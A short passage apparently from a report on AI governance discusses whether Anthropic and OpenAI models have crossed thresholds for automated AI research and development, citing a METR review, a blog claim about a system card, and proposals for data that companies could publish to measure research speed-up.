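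METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

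OpenAI may have crossed a threshold of its own. The personal blog post *2027* claims that a system card of 17 November rates a new OpenAI model "High" for AI self-improvement. A blog post is weak support for this claim, which would need to be confirmed in the system card.

A threshold at a factor of 2 is hard to apply when METR's own estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly publish to narrow this range. These data include the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.
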